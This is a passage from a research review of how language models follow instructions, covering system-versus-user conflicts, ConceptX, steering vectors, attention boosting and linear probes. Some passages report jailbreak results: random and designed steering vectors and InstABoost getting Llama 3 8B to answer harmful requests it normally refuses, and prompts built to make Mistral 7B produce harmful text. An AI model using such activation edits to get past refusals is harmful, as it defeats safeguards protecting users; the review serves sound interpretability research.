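One instruction can also contradict another. Developers expect a system message to take precedence over the user's message. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 100 tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as answering only in English or only in French, and put each constraint in the system message in turn, with the other in the user's message. Six models from around 2024 followed these constraints 75 to 91% of the time when there was no conflict. When there was one, they followed only the system message's constraint in 10 to 46% of responses, averaged over several prompt designs. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message brought the best model, GPT-4o, to 64% on simple prompts. All six models also tended to write in lowercase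 rather than capitals, whichever message asked for lowercase.

Geng and colleagues then put both constraints in the user's message and attributed them to sources of different standing: a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of experts. Among the responses that satisfied exactly one constraint, they counted how many followed the higher-ranking source.

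| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14% | 54% | 57% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 70% | 73% | 78% |

They infer that social rank influences models more than formal roles do, probably because pretraining text often mentions bosses and experts but contains few system messages. The comparison is not quite fair, because the system message always came before the user's, whereas the tests of social rank varied the order. Those tests also switched which constraint came from which source, so a model that ignored the words "CEO" and "intern" should score about 50%. Qwen's 54% is therefore weak evidence of deference to authority, and Claude's 32% suggests that it followed the intern's constraint more often. The evidence for consensus is stronger, because all three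 models scored clearly above 50%.

Laddha and colleagues tested the effect of a message's role separately from its position. They always sent the same operator policy first, either in the system message (the developer message in some models) or as a labelled message from the user. In tasks about calling tools and writing files, models followed the policy over a conflicting instruction less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. This held for all 14 models, with thinking on or off in those that allowed both. The low obedience to system messages in *Control Illusion* is therefore probably not just due to the system message coming first.

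These results don't show whether a model misses the conflict or detects it but fails to resolve it. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) investigated this with linear probes and with a method that measures how parts of a model contribute to its next word. Models detected conflicts between system and user more strongly than conflicts between social ranks, yet resolved only the social ones consistently. From the answers alone, one might well have guessed that models resolve social conflicts better because they detect them better.

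### ConceptX and the words of the prompt

ConceptX, a method from Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, offers explanations in terms of concepts without looking inside the model. It has five steps:

1. A parser finds the content words of the prompt, such as nouns and verbs. ConceptX keeps those with many links in ConceptNet, a large database of relations between words, and treats each one as a concept.
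2. It makes many versions of the prompt, each of which keeps some concepts and changes the others. It can delete a word, replace it with a neutral word chosen by GPT-4o mini, or replace it with its opposite.
3. The model responds to every version.
4. A separate network converts each response into a vector meant to capture its meaning, and ConceptX computes the similarity between this vector and the vector of the original response.
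5. The score of a concept is the average similarity for versions that keep it minus the average for versions that don't. ConceptX then normalises the scores.

In an example from Amara and colleagues, the prompt is "Describe the ideal qualities of a leader in a team". The neutral replacement for "leader" is "individual", and the one for "qualities" is "aspects". "Team" becomes "group", which is close to a synonym, so this replacement might hardly change the response even if "team" was important.

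Suppose ConceptX analyses "Translate the sentence to French" by replacing one concept at a time. In this invented example, the response's similarity to the original is 0.8 when "Translate" is replaced, 0.9 for "sentence" and 0.3 for "French". The two versions that keep "French" average 0.85, so its score before normalisation is 0.85 − 0.3 = 0.55. "Sentence" scores (0.8 + 0.3)/2 − 0.9 = −0.35. This score is negative because one of the versions that keep "sentence" lacks "French", not because "sentence" made the response less like the original. ConceptX reduces this problem by also sampling versions with several replacements, when its limit on the number of versions allows.

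ConceptX's scores identify influential words. Amara and colleagues added "You are a woman" or "You are a man" to neutral requests such as "Describe an ideal CEO". ConceptX ranked the gendered word first or second in over half of the cases, compared with fewer than 10% for TokenSHAP, an earlier method that scores every token. In another test, they deleted the highest-scoring word from prompts designed to make Mistral 7B produce harmful text. The attacks' success rate fell from 46% to 24%, compared with 38% after deleting a random word. But asking GPT-4o mini to name the most harmful word and deleting that word worked about as well (23%).

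A "concept" in ConceptX is a word in the input, not a state of the model. The parser and the database choose the concepts before the model processes the prompt, so the concepts would be the same for a model that knew no French. "Translate the sentence to French" and "Put this in the language of Molière" have no content words in common, so ConceptX would extract unrelated concepts from them even if the model represented both requests identically. ConceptX also ignores words such as "not", as Amara and colleagues acknowledge, so it would find the same concepts in "Answer in French" and "Do not answer in French". Because it compares meanings, it may give a low score to a word like "lowercase", which determines the form of the response but not its meaning.

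### Two processes with the same answers

Prompt experiments show which parts of the input causally affect the answer. If replacing "French" while keeping everything else the same changes the answer, any explanation of the model must predict that change. Such results can rule out explanations. For example, if a request for French gave the model a fixed goal that determined the language of every later answer, contrary examples would have no effect.

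But quite different explanations may survive. Suppose a user asks for translations into Russian, N earlier answers are in French, and the model switches to French as N grows. Perhaps the model revises its belief about what the user wants, counting each French answer as evidence that the request was a mistake. (Bayesian accounts of examples in the prompt develop this idea.) Or perhaps it retains the goal of answering in Russian, but each French answer strengthens a copying mechanism that eventually overrides the goal. Either process could produce the curve

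P(Russian) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − bN))

In belief revision, a is the model's initial confidence that the user wants Russian (as log odds), and b is the weight of each French answer as evidence. In copying, a is the influence of the goal on the output, and b is the influence that each French answer adds to copying. If a = 4 and b = 0.25, both processes predict that the model answers in Russian 88% of the time after 8 examples, 50% after 16 and 12% after 24, so fitting the curve more precisely would not help to decide between them.

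Hermes-4 70B's written reasoning contains cases that look like each process. In one trial, after 43 French examples, the reasoning was that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake, and the model answered in French. In another, the reasoning gave "USA" as the right answer, but the model's answer was "EU". Written reasoning is too unreliable to prove that either process occurs, but these cases give some reason to take both seriously.

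A different prompt might distinguish belief revision from copying. Camassa and Shiller told six models that the earlier answers were hardcoded. If the models had been revising their beliefs, they should stop treating those answers as evidence, while a copying mechanism might continue as before. Instruction following rose from 14% to 54% in Gemma-3 12B but only from 37% to 46% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it fell from 100% to 52% in Llama 3.3 70B. However, the hint also reminded the model to "take care" to follow the instruction, which could strengthen the original goal and help it override copying. The experiment needs a control that gives the reminder without revealing where the answers came from.

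Asking models what they would do is a poor substitute for testing them. When Camassa and Shiller asked models to predict whether they would follow the instruction or the examples, the predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but always predicting that they would follow the examples would have been right 73% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of trials but did so in 93%.

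A researcher with access to activations could look for a representation of the requested language and track it as N grows. If the model is revising its belief, the representation should change from Russian to French before the model answers in French. If the model is copying, the representation should still indicate Russian when the French answer appears.

### Inferring representations from behaviour

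Psychologists would reply that they learned a great deal about mental representations before anyone could record much from a working brain. Inferring representations from behaviour works when competing hypotheses predict different behaviour in a feasible experiment, and when a quantity inferred from one set of experiments predicts the results of others.

Laddha and colleagues carried out a test of this kind with a model of choice that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed. It gives each option i a strength v_i, and the probability of choosing i from a set is

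P(i) = v_i / (sum of the strengths of all options in the set)

If models choose between instructions in this way, each source (operator, user, tool result and so on) should have the same strength whatever it competes with. Suppose the user's instruction has strength 3 and a saved note has strength 1. The model would then follow the user in 3/4, or 75%, of conflicts between them. If a tool result with strength 2 is added to the conflict, the model should follow the user in 3/6, or 50%, of cases.

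They estimated strengths from conflicts between two instructions, allowing for the order of the lines, and used them to predict the outcome of conflicts among three or five. Including a strength for each source improved the predictions for both gpt-oss models and in 10 of 14 tests of Qwen 3.5 models, but in only 3 of 10 tests of Qwen 3 models. Something in gpt-oss probably gives sources a fairly stable weight, but that weight could depend on a concept of authority or on learned associations with the format of each message. For most Qwen 3 models, it would be unsafe to infer even a stable weight. Psychology has an advantage here, because experiments on many people can reveal something about a common human mind, while an inference about one language model may not hold for the next.

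## Steering vectors for format, length and keyword instructions

Different internal processes can produce the same answers, so a more direct experiment changes the activations and leaves the prompt alone. Stolfo and colleagues did this for instructions that a program can check. They added their difference-in-means vectors to the activations on new prompts and counted how often the model's output satisfied the instruction. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

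### Choosing the layer and the strength

IFEval prompts often combine a request with several instructions. Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the instructions and add them back to the requests in new combinations. This gave about 450 examples for each format instruction, and none repeated a combination from the test.

They then tried the vector at a range of layers, adding it at one layer at a time and at every token. Accuracy alone would be a poor guide to the best layer, because a reply that repeats one sentence in capitals forever satisfies "use only capital letters". So they also measured each reply's perplexity (how hard the text is to predict) with the small model GPT-2. Repetitive text is very easy to predict, so they rejected any layer at which some replies had perplexity below a threshold. They chose the most accurate remaining layer, or left the model unsteered if none improved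 accuracy. The procedure is sensible, but it used only eight validation prompts for each format instruction, so one or two lucky replies could decide which layer they used.

For formats and languages, the researchers set the steering strength using the rule described earlier, which moves an activation to its average position on prompts that contain the instruction. For length, they set it by hand. For keywords, the rule's value was often too low, perhaps because the average included prompts on which the model had not followed the instruction, so they tried four strengths, up to about twice that value.

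### Format and language

Without any written instruction, the models satisfied the format instructions about 10% of the time by accident, for instance by writing a sentence that needed no comma. Steering raised this to about 30%. With the written instruction, accuracy was between 60% and 90% before steering, and steering clearly improved two of the four models. Steering alone therefore added about 20 percentage points to the accidental rate, between a quarter and two fifths of the 50 to 80 points added by the written instruction.

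The results varied widely between instructions, which the average does not show. For writing in all capitals or all lowercase, the vector alone worked better than the written instruction in Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma. The JSON vector is easy to interpret because it made the token "json" and opening brackets more likely. Without the written instruction, however, it helped on the validation prompts in only one of the four models. The vector for adding a title in angle brackets sometimes made a model write "<<<" repeatedly. It seems to have represented the symbols around a title but not the task of writing one.

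Results for languages varied by model. Stolfo and colleagues built vectors for 19 languages, not including French. In validation without a written request for the language, 17 of these vectors improved on the unsteered model in Gemma 2 9B, but only 7 did in Mistral. The German vector worked in all four models.

GPT-4o checked whether the steered replies still answered the request by writing yes-or-no questions about each request and scoring the replies against them. Steering lowered the scores by roughly as much as adding the written instruction did. Some replies were much worse, including one that listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the 13 colonies.

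### Length and keywords

Stolfo and colleagues built a single vector from requests such as "Be concise", because a separate vector for every possible word limit would be impractical. Adjusting the vector's strength changes how short the output is. Phi-3's plot for a film about dreams and fist fights ran to 15 sentences without steering, 3 at strength 20, and 1 at strength 40. At strength 20, the vector also made the model keep to written limits of one to five sentences more often.

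This is weaker evidence of a concept than it looks, because anything that shortens replies will help the model stay within an upper limit. Vectors for exact lengths are more informative. Vectors built from "Answer using n sentences" significantly improved accuracy for four of the five values of n when the prompt also stated the number. For four sentences, reply lengths clustered more tightly around four. A good control would be to steer with the three-sentence vector while the prompt asks for four, since this would distinguish a representation of the number from a general tendency to count sentences or be brief.

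Each keyword needed its own vector, built from only 20 requests with phrases such as "please include the word" added. These vectors made the models include the required word more often. But when Stolfo and colleagues used the same method to ban words, the vectors often promoted the words they were meant to exclude. The vector for avoiding "fish" raised the probability of "fish" and "marine", and the one for avoiding "water vapor" raised the probability of "water" and the Spanish "agua".

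Chalmers's distinction between an active concept and a goal explains this well. "Do not use the word fish" activates the concept of fish, and the difference between activations with and without the ban contains that concept. "Agua" suggests that the vector carried a meaning and not just the spelling in the prompt. But whatever makes the instruction a ban either was missing from the vector or had little effect when added to other prompts.

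Subtracting the vector for including a word worked much better. In one example, Phi-3 used "steps" in a guide to business software although the prompt had banned "step". With the inclusion vector subtracted, it wrote "comprehensive guide" instead. This method is effective, but the model probably doesn't follow bans this way on its own, because a written ban on "fish" seems to move the activations towards fish, while subtracting the vector moves them away from it.

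### The missing sentence

One IFEval instruction requires the reply to end with an exact sentence, such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?" Without the written instruction, Stolfo and colleagues found no layer in any of the four models at which steering helped with it. The reason is that the required sentence changes from prompt to prompt. The difference in activations for prompt i might be

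v_i = k + c_i

where k is common to all requests for a fixed ending and c_i represents the particular sentence. Averaging keeps k. If the N sentences have unrelated directions of equal length, the average of the c_i is only 1/√N as long as each one. With 450 different sentences, less than 5% of the length would remain, and it would be a blend of all the sentences. A model steered with this vector might be ready to end with a set phrase, but nothing in the prompt or the vector would indicate which phrase.

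If this is right, the vector should be more useful when the prompt contains the written instruction. The results roughly match this prediction. With the instruction in the prompt, steering at some layer helped in three of the four models, though again on only eight validation prompts each.

The failure also shows that the successes depend heavily on how the researcher groups the prompts. The German vector encodes German because every prompt used to compute it asked for German. A vector averaged over requests for 19 different languages would presumably lose the particular language in the same way, and might at most represent that the user wants some specific language. He and colleagues are right that a steering experiment can succeed without revealing what a vector represents, but this failed experiment revealed quite a lot about what its vector represents.

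### Two instructions at once and vectors from another model

Real requests combine instructions. Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 to use a given format and keep its reply short, or to write in lowercase and avoid a given word, and compliance with both instructions improved. They added the two vectors at different layers because earlier work had found that merging several vectors into one mostly failed. If each vector simply represented a concept that the model could combine with others, one might have expected the merged vector to work as well.

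They also added vectors from the instruction-tuned Gemma models to the base versions, which were trained only to predict text. The base models' accuracy rose both with and without a written instruction. In the 2-billion-parameter base model, vectors from the tuned model worked better than its own. One explanation is that the base model can already carry out these instructions and tuning mainly improves how it represents the request. But a vector that raises the probability of "json" fairly directly should also transfer between two such similar models, so transfer doesn't establish that they share a concept of the format.

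### Role conflicts and random vectors

Steering might strengthen one instruction, or it might make a model more compliant in general. Zeng came across this difference while trying to make Llama 3.1 8B prioritize system messages over user messages. Linear probes on the activations just before the reply predicted which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow, or whether it would follow neither, with an AUROC above 0.89. The probes' directions for system–user conflicts were almost perpendicular to those for conflicts of social rank.

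In Zeng's analysis of the reply's first word, the two instructions pushed in opposite directions in 26% of system–user conflicts and 16% of majority–minority conflicts. In these cases, the system instruction seems to have won about 11% of the time, and the majority instruction about 72%.

Because the model deferred to majorities so readily, Zeng tried to make it defer to system messages in the same way. Zeng computed the steering vector by subtracting the average activation on system–user conflicts from the average on majority–minority conflicts. In one test, the system message required at least ten uses of the word "like" in an explanation of linear regression, while the user asked for fewer than two. With strong steering, the model used the word 20 times, as the system message required. When the two instructions were swapped, it used the word 339 times, although the system message now required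 fewer than two.

Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following whichever role gives the instruction. The examples could also be explained by strong steering damaging the model and making it repeat itself. When the system and the user disagreed about how long an answer about China's capital should be, the vector shortened the answer whichever of them had asked for brevity. At the highest strength, one of the answers was "I is a fascinating city known at the West."

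A random vector of the same norm also shortened the answers when the system message asked for brevity. In the reverse order it had no visible effect, but the answers there were already only about one word long. Zeng takes the shortening as a sign that even random steering can increase compliance. These results come from a handful of prompts and one model. Experiments on answer length need a random control because a random vector may also shorten answers, and the length experiments of Stolfo and colleagues would have benefited from one. The control matters less when the instruction is to write in German, since a random vector is very unlikely to make a model do that.

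Another of Zeng's examples shows that whether a reply counts as compliant depends on how compliance is defined. For a blog post about Japan, the system message required French and the user required English. Without steering, the model apologised in English and then wrote the post in French. With mild steering, it wrote in English that it could only respond in French, and offered to write the post. Zeng calls this second reply a compromise between the two roles, but it contains no French and no blog post.

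*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested the same model on four kinds of conflict, such as JSON against plain text. Steering with a vector that averaged one probe for each kind raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%, so the earlier failure to raise obedience to system messages does not show that the model lacks a suitable direction. Steering along the direction that best separated the activations raised compliance only to 16%, and it also caused refusals and repetition.

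### Boosting attention to the instruction

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, strengthened instructions without adding any vector to the activations. When attention brings information to a token, it distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. Their method, InstABoost, adds a constant B to the score of every instruction token before the model turns scores into weights, in all heads and layers. If the instruction had a share p of the weight in some head, its new share is

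p′ = Mp / (Mp + 1 − p), where M = e^B

Suppose the instruction "Translate the sentence to French" has 20% of the weight and the rest of the prompt has 80%. With M = 4, the instruction's share rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8), or 50%. With M = 16, it rises to 80%, which leaves only 20% for everything else, including the sentence to translate.

Guardieiro and colleagues analysed this trade-off in a simplified model of a transformer that applies if–then rules. If m rules from the instruction and k rules from the rest of the prompt apply at some step, the boost multiplies the influence that the rest needs to override the instruction by roughly

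(m·e^B + k) / (m + k)

With one instruction rule, three competing rules and e^B = 5, the competing text has to push twice as hard. But useful context also counts as competing text, so too large a boost should make a model neglect the question. Real models don't consist of such rules, but a related method did produce this failure. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026) developed SpotLight, which Guardieiro and colleagues describe as guaranteeing the instruction a minimum share of attention. When they raised that share to 40% in a prompt to define art in a sad tone, the model wrote about its sadness and didn't address art.

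They compared these methods on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B. The table shows average success by type of task. "Best designed vector" refers to the best of five ways to build a steering vector. The jailbreak tasks measure whether a method gets the model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

| Type of task | No instruction | Written instruction | Random vector | Best designed vector | InstABoost |
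|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persona | 16% | 86% | 26% | 59% | 93% |
| Emotion | 4% | 69% | 3% | 53% | 88% |
| Jailbreak | 1% | 0% | 83% | 66% | 59% |
| Question answering | 59% | 63% | 54% | 59% | 63% |
| Toxicity | 5% | 64% | 31% | 48% | 62% |

The paper gives too little attention to the column for random vectors. On emotion, random vectors achieved nothing while the best designed vector reached 53%, so the designed vector's direction mattered. On jailbreaks, random vectors did better than every designed vector and better than InstABoost. It is implausible that a random vector represents the concept of answering harmful requests, so refusal is probably just easy to disrupt. Without the random control, 66% would have looked like good evidence for a meaningful direction.

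InstABoost has an advantage on the missing-sentence problem because it keeps the sentence in the prompt and increases the influence of its exact words, with no averaging that could lose them. Guardieiro and colleagues did not test that instruction, however. The gains on persona and emotion tasks suggest that some instructions fail because the rest of the prompt has too much influence, even though the model could follow them. More attention to the instruction did not improve results on question answering or toxicity, so those failures probably have other causes.

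Attention boosting, though, explains even less than steering about which concepts the model uses. The researcher marks the instruction by hand, and the operation is the same whether the marked words ask for French, German or a sad tone. It shows that the model's attention to these words affects the output, but not what the model extracts from them.

### Direction and length of an activation

Two steering methods can use the same concept direction and still produce replies of very different quality. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) explain this by separating an activation's direction from its length. Adding a vector changes both, by amounts that depend on the original activation.

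Suppose the first number of an activation is its position along the direction for German and the second stands for everything else. The rule that Stolfo and colleagues use for formats might move two activations to the same position, 7, and produce (7, 1) and (7, 24). The first points almost exactly towards German, with a cosine of 0.99 to the German direction. The second has a length of 25, so its cosine is only 0.28. If the model reads concepts from an activation's direction, steering has made the first activation far more German than the second.

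Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether models store concepts this way. In seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, they trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes on activations rescaled to the same length did about as well as probes on the original activations, and probes given only the length performed close to chance.

Some researchers had proposed steering by rotation, which changes an activation's direction but not its length. Aparin and Gaintseva compared this with adding a vector that turns the activation by the same angle but also lengthens it. Strong rotation made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, and addition did less harm. Lengthening the activations by 20% after a strong rotation reduced perplexity on Wikipedia passages by a factor of about 1.8 and changed performance on the target behaviour by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

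Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that keeping an activation's length fixed leaves too little room for other information. For example, suppose an activation is (3, 4), where the first number is its component along the German direction and the second is everything else. Its length is 5. Adding 5 along the German direction gives (8, 4), which leaves everything else unchanged. Scaling the result back to length 5 gives roughly (4.5, 2.2), which reduces everything else by almost half. This hypothesis fits the results, though they did not measure what information the activations lost. They also steered at only one layer per model and did not test instructions about format or language.

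If a steering vector for German produces gibberish, its direction may be right but the resulting activation may have the wrong magnitude. Gao (2026) reports that overall trends in steering are reliable while outcomes for single samples are not, and attributes this to the geometry of the representations. This is a serious limitation for an explanation that should predict particular failures.

### From control to explanation

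Even if adding a vector steers the model perfectly into writing German, this does not show that the vector is the model's concept of German, because many vectors can have the same effect. If v makes the model write German and later layers ignore some other direction w, then v + w produces the same replies. A researcher who judged the vectors by these replies could not tell which of them, if either, was the concept.

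The directions that best detect a concept differ from those that best produce it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this for truthfulness and sentiment in every model they tested, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Where Steering Signals Come From* suggests a likely reason, which is that activations recording a behaviour already in the text, such as emoji use, are apparently poor at producing more of it. Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that requests a behaviour, before any answer, succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with only 20% for vectors averaged over answers that display the behaviour.

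Stolfo and colleagues read activations at the last token of the prompt, so their German vector may represent that the model is about to write German more than it represents the German language. Such a vector would still help explain instruction following, because that explanation needs a state that links the request to the reply. But this is a narrower claim than saying they found a concept that the model also uses to recognise German text or answer questions about German grammar.

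Adding a vector also shows only that the vector can make the model write German. The model may not use it when a user writes "Answer in German". The removal test described earlier would show whether it does, and Stolfo and colleagues have already built the German vector and an Italian one to compare it with.

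## Is there one internal signal for obeying instructions?

Stolfo and colleagues had to build a separate steering vector for each instruction, such as writing in German or in capital letters. A model might also have a signal common to all instructions, which indicates that it is about to do what the prompt asks. A developer could use such a signal to predict failures on untested instructions before the reply begins. Finding one would also suggest that the model has a concept of obeying in addition to concepts such as "German".

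Two studies looked for a common signal with linear probes, and neither found one. Heo and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's coming reply would follow the instruction. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, trained probes to tell whether a given reply fits the request. Heo and colleagues think that a model's internal state may already reflect whether it will comply before it starts writing, whereas Rocchetti and Ferrara think that models check the reply while writing it and do not plan it beforehand.

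### Predicting success before the reply

Heo and colleagues used five types of instruction from IFEval: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a keyword a minimum number of times, include placeholders in square brackets, and end with an exact phrase. They combined each type with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé or a joke about programmers. Four models answered the prompts, always choosing the most probable next token, and a program checked the answers. The probes used the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the reply began.

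To test the probes on new tasks, Heo and colleagues trained them on 70% of the tasks and tested them on the rest. To test them on new instruction types, they trained them on four types and tested them on the fifth. The table shows the resulting AUROC. Its last column is calculated from the success rates Heo and colleagues report for each type.

| Model | Probe, new tasks | Probe, new instruction types | Knowing only the instruction type |
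|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

The probes did well on new tasks but barely better than chance on new types of instruction. Heo and colleagues conclude that there may be no "global" dimension of instruction following, but that within familiar types a model's internal state predicts whether it will succeed.

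The last column makes the second half of this conclusion doubtful. The five types of instruction differed widely in difficulty. Phi-3 always used a keyword as often as required, but it ended with the exact phrase only 14% of the time. A predictor that ranked prompts only by how often the model succeeds on their type of instruction would score slightly higher than the probe in all four models. This assumes that the test on new tasks pooled all five types, as the paper's description suggests. If it did, the probes may have learned only to recognise the type of instruction. That would also explain why they failed on new types, since recognising the type doesn't help to rank prompts that all share it.

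*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) showed that probes for a concept can score above chance even when the activations do not contain that concept, if they contain a feature correlated with it.

Agarwal (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* and included the missing baseline. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, then used probes at the end of the prompt to predict which of these the next recipe would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 65% for always giving the most common answer. The model avoided some ingredients much more often than others (heavy cream in 94% of cases, garlic in only 19%), and a predictor that used only these rates was right 77.4% of the time. Nearly all of the probe's 6.4-point advantage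 over that predictor came from soy sauce and sugar. Heo and colleagues could make the same comparison by computing the AUROC on new tasks separately for each type of instruction.

A second experiment tested whether four training types were too few to learn a general signal from. It used 23 types in eight categories, with 20 tasks per type, and the average AUROC for an unseen category was still between 0.41 and 0.57. Scores for single categories ranged from 0.10 to 0.95, but some are based on very little data. Mistral obeyed the punctuation instruction in 6% of cases, or about one reply in 20, so its score of 0.94 for that category reflects little more than the probe ranking one reply near the top.

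### Pushing activations towards success

A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, so Heo and colleagues also added that direction to the activations to see whether the model complied more often. They replaced each activation R at the end of the prompt with R + αD, where D is the probe's direction and α sets the strength. For comparison, they added random directions.

| Model | Unchanged | Random direction | Probe's direction |
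|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 54% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 56% | 64% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 71% | 63% | 74% |

The gains are some evidence against the deflationary reading of the probes, because it isn't obvious why a direction that only identifies the type of instruction should raise compliance when random directions lower it. But the gains are small, and the design is biased towards finding them. Heo and colleagues chose α on a validation set, and they trained the probe on the same prompts they used for the intervention. They report similar but slightly worse results with separate prompts.

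If the direction represents something like obedience, subtracting it should make a model disobey more than a random direction does. In Mistral, the success rate fell to 54%, compared with 56% for a random direction, and in Phi-3 it fell to 60%, compared with 63%. Heo and colleagues say these differences are not significant, so the drops could be due to the disruption that a change in any direction might cause. They kept α low to protect the quality of the replies, and a larger α might have shown a clear difference.

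They also intervened in the last layer, after which the model only converts the activation into probabilities for the next token. A change there can alter the opening of the reply, which can lead to a more compliant reply, but it can't alter how the model processed the instruction. So the experiment is a poor test of whether D represents anything the model uses to understand the request.

To find out what the direction D represents, Heo and colleagues altered 20 prompts that banned certain words. They gave the model a more familiar task, made the instruction easier, or reworded the prompt, with five versions of each change. Then they measured how closely the resulting shift in activations aligned with D. In both models they tested, Llama 2 7B and 13B, rewording aligned with D most closely. They conclude that success depends on how the model encodes the phrasing, and that this is why prompt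 engineering works.

If the paper is right about the alignment, D is a bad candidate for a concept, because a concept should stay the same when someone rewords the instruction. The explanation of prompt engineering also requires that the rewordings which moved activations towards success produced more compliant replies, but the paper reports no success rates for the reworded prompts.

### One probe for nine kinds of request

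Rocchetti and Ferrara covered a wider range of requests, with nine tasks: write a given number of characters, write a given number of words, include a word, exclude a word, produce JSON, and match a requested topic, sentiment, level of formality or level of toxicity. They used instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the replies in their data met the request and half did not, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

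Rocchetti and Ferrara trained a specialist probe for each of the nine tasks and a general probe on all nine together. The general probe's accuracy was 0.68, 0.72 and 0.63 in the three models, while the specialists averaged about 0.75, 0.76 and 0.71. Their claim that the general probes "consistently underperform" the specialists is true of these averages but not of every task, since the general probe was more accurate than the topic specialist in all three models.

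They take the gap as a sign that the tasks share little. But a probe trained on one task could beat a general probe even if a common signal existed, because it can combine that signal with cues particular to its task. The general probe's accuracy of 0.68 does not show that there is a common signal either. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. In word-count prompts, the first number is +1 for a fitting reply and −1 for a wrong one, and the second is always 0. In topic prompts, the first is always 0, and the second is +1 or −1. A general probe that adds the two numbers is right every time, although the tasks share no signal. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so a single probe could easily combine nine unrelated rules.

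Cross-task transfer distinguishes these possibilities. In the invented model, a probe trained only on word counts uses the first number, which is always 0 in topic prompts, so it does no better than chance on them. If there were a common signal, the probe would succeed on both word-count and topic prompts. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that transfer between real tasks was weak and occurred mainly between tasks that require similar skills. Heo and colleagues' probes similarly failed on new instruction types. Weak transfer is stronger evidence against a common signal than the gap between general and specialist probes.

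#### Null-space ablation

Their third test removes the information that one task's probe uses and measures how much worse another task's probe becomes. The method comes from *Null It Out* (2020). The null space of a probe with weights θ consists of all the activations that lie no distance along θ. To move an activation x into the null space, one multiplies it by a projection matrix:

x′ = (I − θθᵀ / θᵀθ) x

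Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and the second term subtracts the part of x along θ. In the earlier examples, the activation (5, 5) lies 7 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8), so the projection subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). After the projection, the old probe gives every activation the same score.

A new probe may still find the property in what remains. The full method therefore trains another probe on the projected activations, removes its direction too, and continues for several rounds. In the notation of *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), each round updates the projection as

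P_(i+1) = P_i (I − θ_i θ_iᵀ / θ_iᵀ θ_i)

where θ_i is the direction found in round i. The final matrix keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null spaces of all the probes.

If all nine tasks used one signal, removing the directions for word count should ruin the probes for topic, JSON and the rest. Some tasks are easier to probe than others, so Rocchetti and Ferrara normalise the drop in accuracy. One can do this, for example, by dividing the drop by the probe's original advantage over chance:

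drop = (a − a′) / (a − 0.5)

where a and a′ are the accuracies before and after removal. A probe that falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and one that falls from 0.6 to 0.55 have both lost half of their advantage.

Most removals had little effect on other tasks. The exceptions were often one-sided, meaning that removing the first task's directions harmed the probe for the second, but removing the second task's directions did not harm the probe for the first. This can happen when both tasks need the same skill but one also needs others.

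This method can exaggerate connections between tasks. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared a single well-chosen projection with 35 rounds of the repeated method for removing gender from text representations. Most of the benefit came as soon as linear probes could no longer detect gender, and the paper attributes the effects of further rounds to the loss of dimensions. A drop on a second task may therefore result only from lost dimensions, which can be tested by removing the same number of random directions. Rocchetti and Ferrara found few large drops, so this problem casts more doubt on the connections they report than on their argument against a common signal.

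They call the ablation causal, and it does change the activations. But they measure its effect on the accuracy of another probe, not on what the model writes, and they acknowledge that it is "primarily diagnostic". *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this disconnect between probe and model as a main limitation of the approach. If the model ignored word limits but kept to the topic when the directions for word count were removed as it wrote, that would be evidence about how it follows instructions.

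Rocchetti and Ferrara propose that models coordinate many separate skills. To support this, they grouped the tasks by how similar their probes' directions were. The grouping method always returns groups, even if the tasks share no skills, so the evidence has to come from agreement between models. There is some agreement, since excluding a word and judging toxicity fell into the same broad group in all three models. Rocchetti and Ferrara also say that the structural tasks tend to group together, which they did in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama, however, the character count stood alone, the word count joined toxicity and sentiment, and JSON joined formality and topic.

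### Planning a reply or checking it

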